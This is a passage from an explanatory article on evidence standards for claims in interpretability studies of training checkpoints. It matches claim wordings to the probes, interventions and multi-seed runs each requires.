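The paper exempts exploratory work meant to find hypotheses, studies of what people understand from an explanation, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. Exempting exploration is reasonable because researchers should be able to look at a curve without first running 20 controls. But in checkpoint studies, researchers often find a date in the same curves they later present as evidence for it. Even if the search was exempt, a published date still needs a test on data or runs not used to choose it.

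### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels: observing an association, intervening on a component, and showing what would have happened on a particular input under a different intervention. A probe provides only the first, so it can support the claim that information is readable from a layer, but not that the model computes it there. In their pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of 185 claims were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method supports. The share fell to 47% when they excluded conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

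A language model made the main classifications, and when the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it flagged only 41.9%. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the paper's range of 47 to 54%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure describes wording and doesn't mean half the findings are wrong.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses, and showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They also ask how components work together and what stays the same across seeds. The table applies these distinctions to claims about training. Each claim needs its own evidence plus the evidence required for the relevant claims above it.

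| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The score rose in this run" | The raw curve, with a paired interval on the same test items |
| "Training made this information easier to read" | Several untrained controls |
| "It became readable between steps 1,000 and 2,000" | An onset rule fixed in advance, a threshold sweep and an injection test |
| "The model uses this information at step 2,000" | An intervention on it at that step that changes the output more than a control intervention does |
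| "This head copies the earlier token at step 2,000" | Interventions that rule out other accounts of what the head does |
| "This mechanism formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in this run" | Tests of the parts and how they work together, at checkpoints on both sides of the interval |
| "This mechanism forms at this stage" | Similar dates in several independent training runs, with their range |

The study also has to report which models its last claim covers. Ten seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia can support a claim about that model and training recipe, but a claim about language models in general would need runs with other architectures, sizes and training data.
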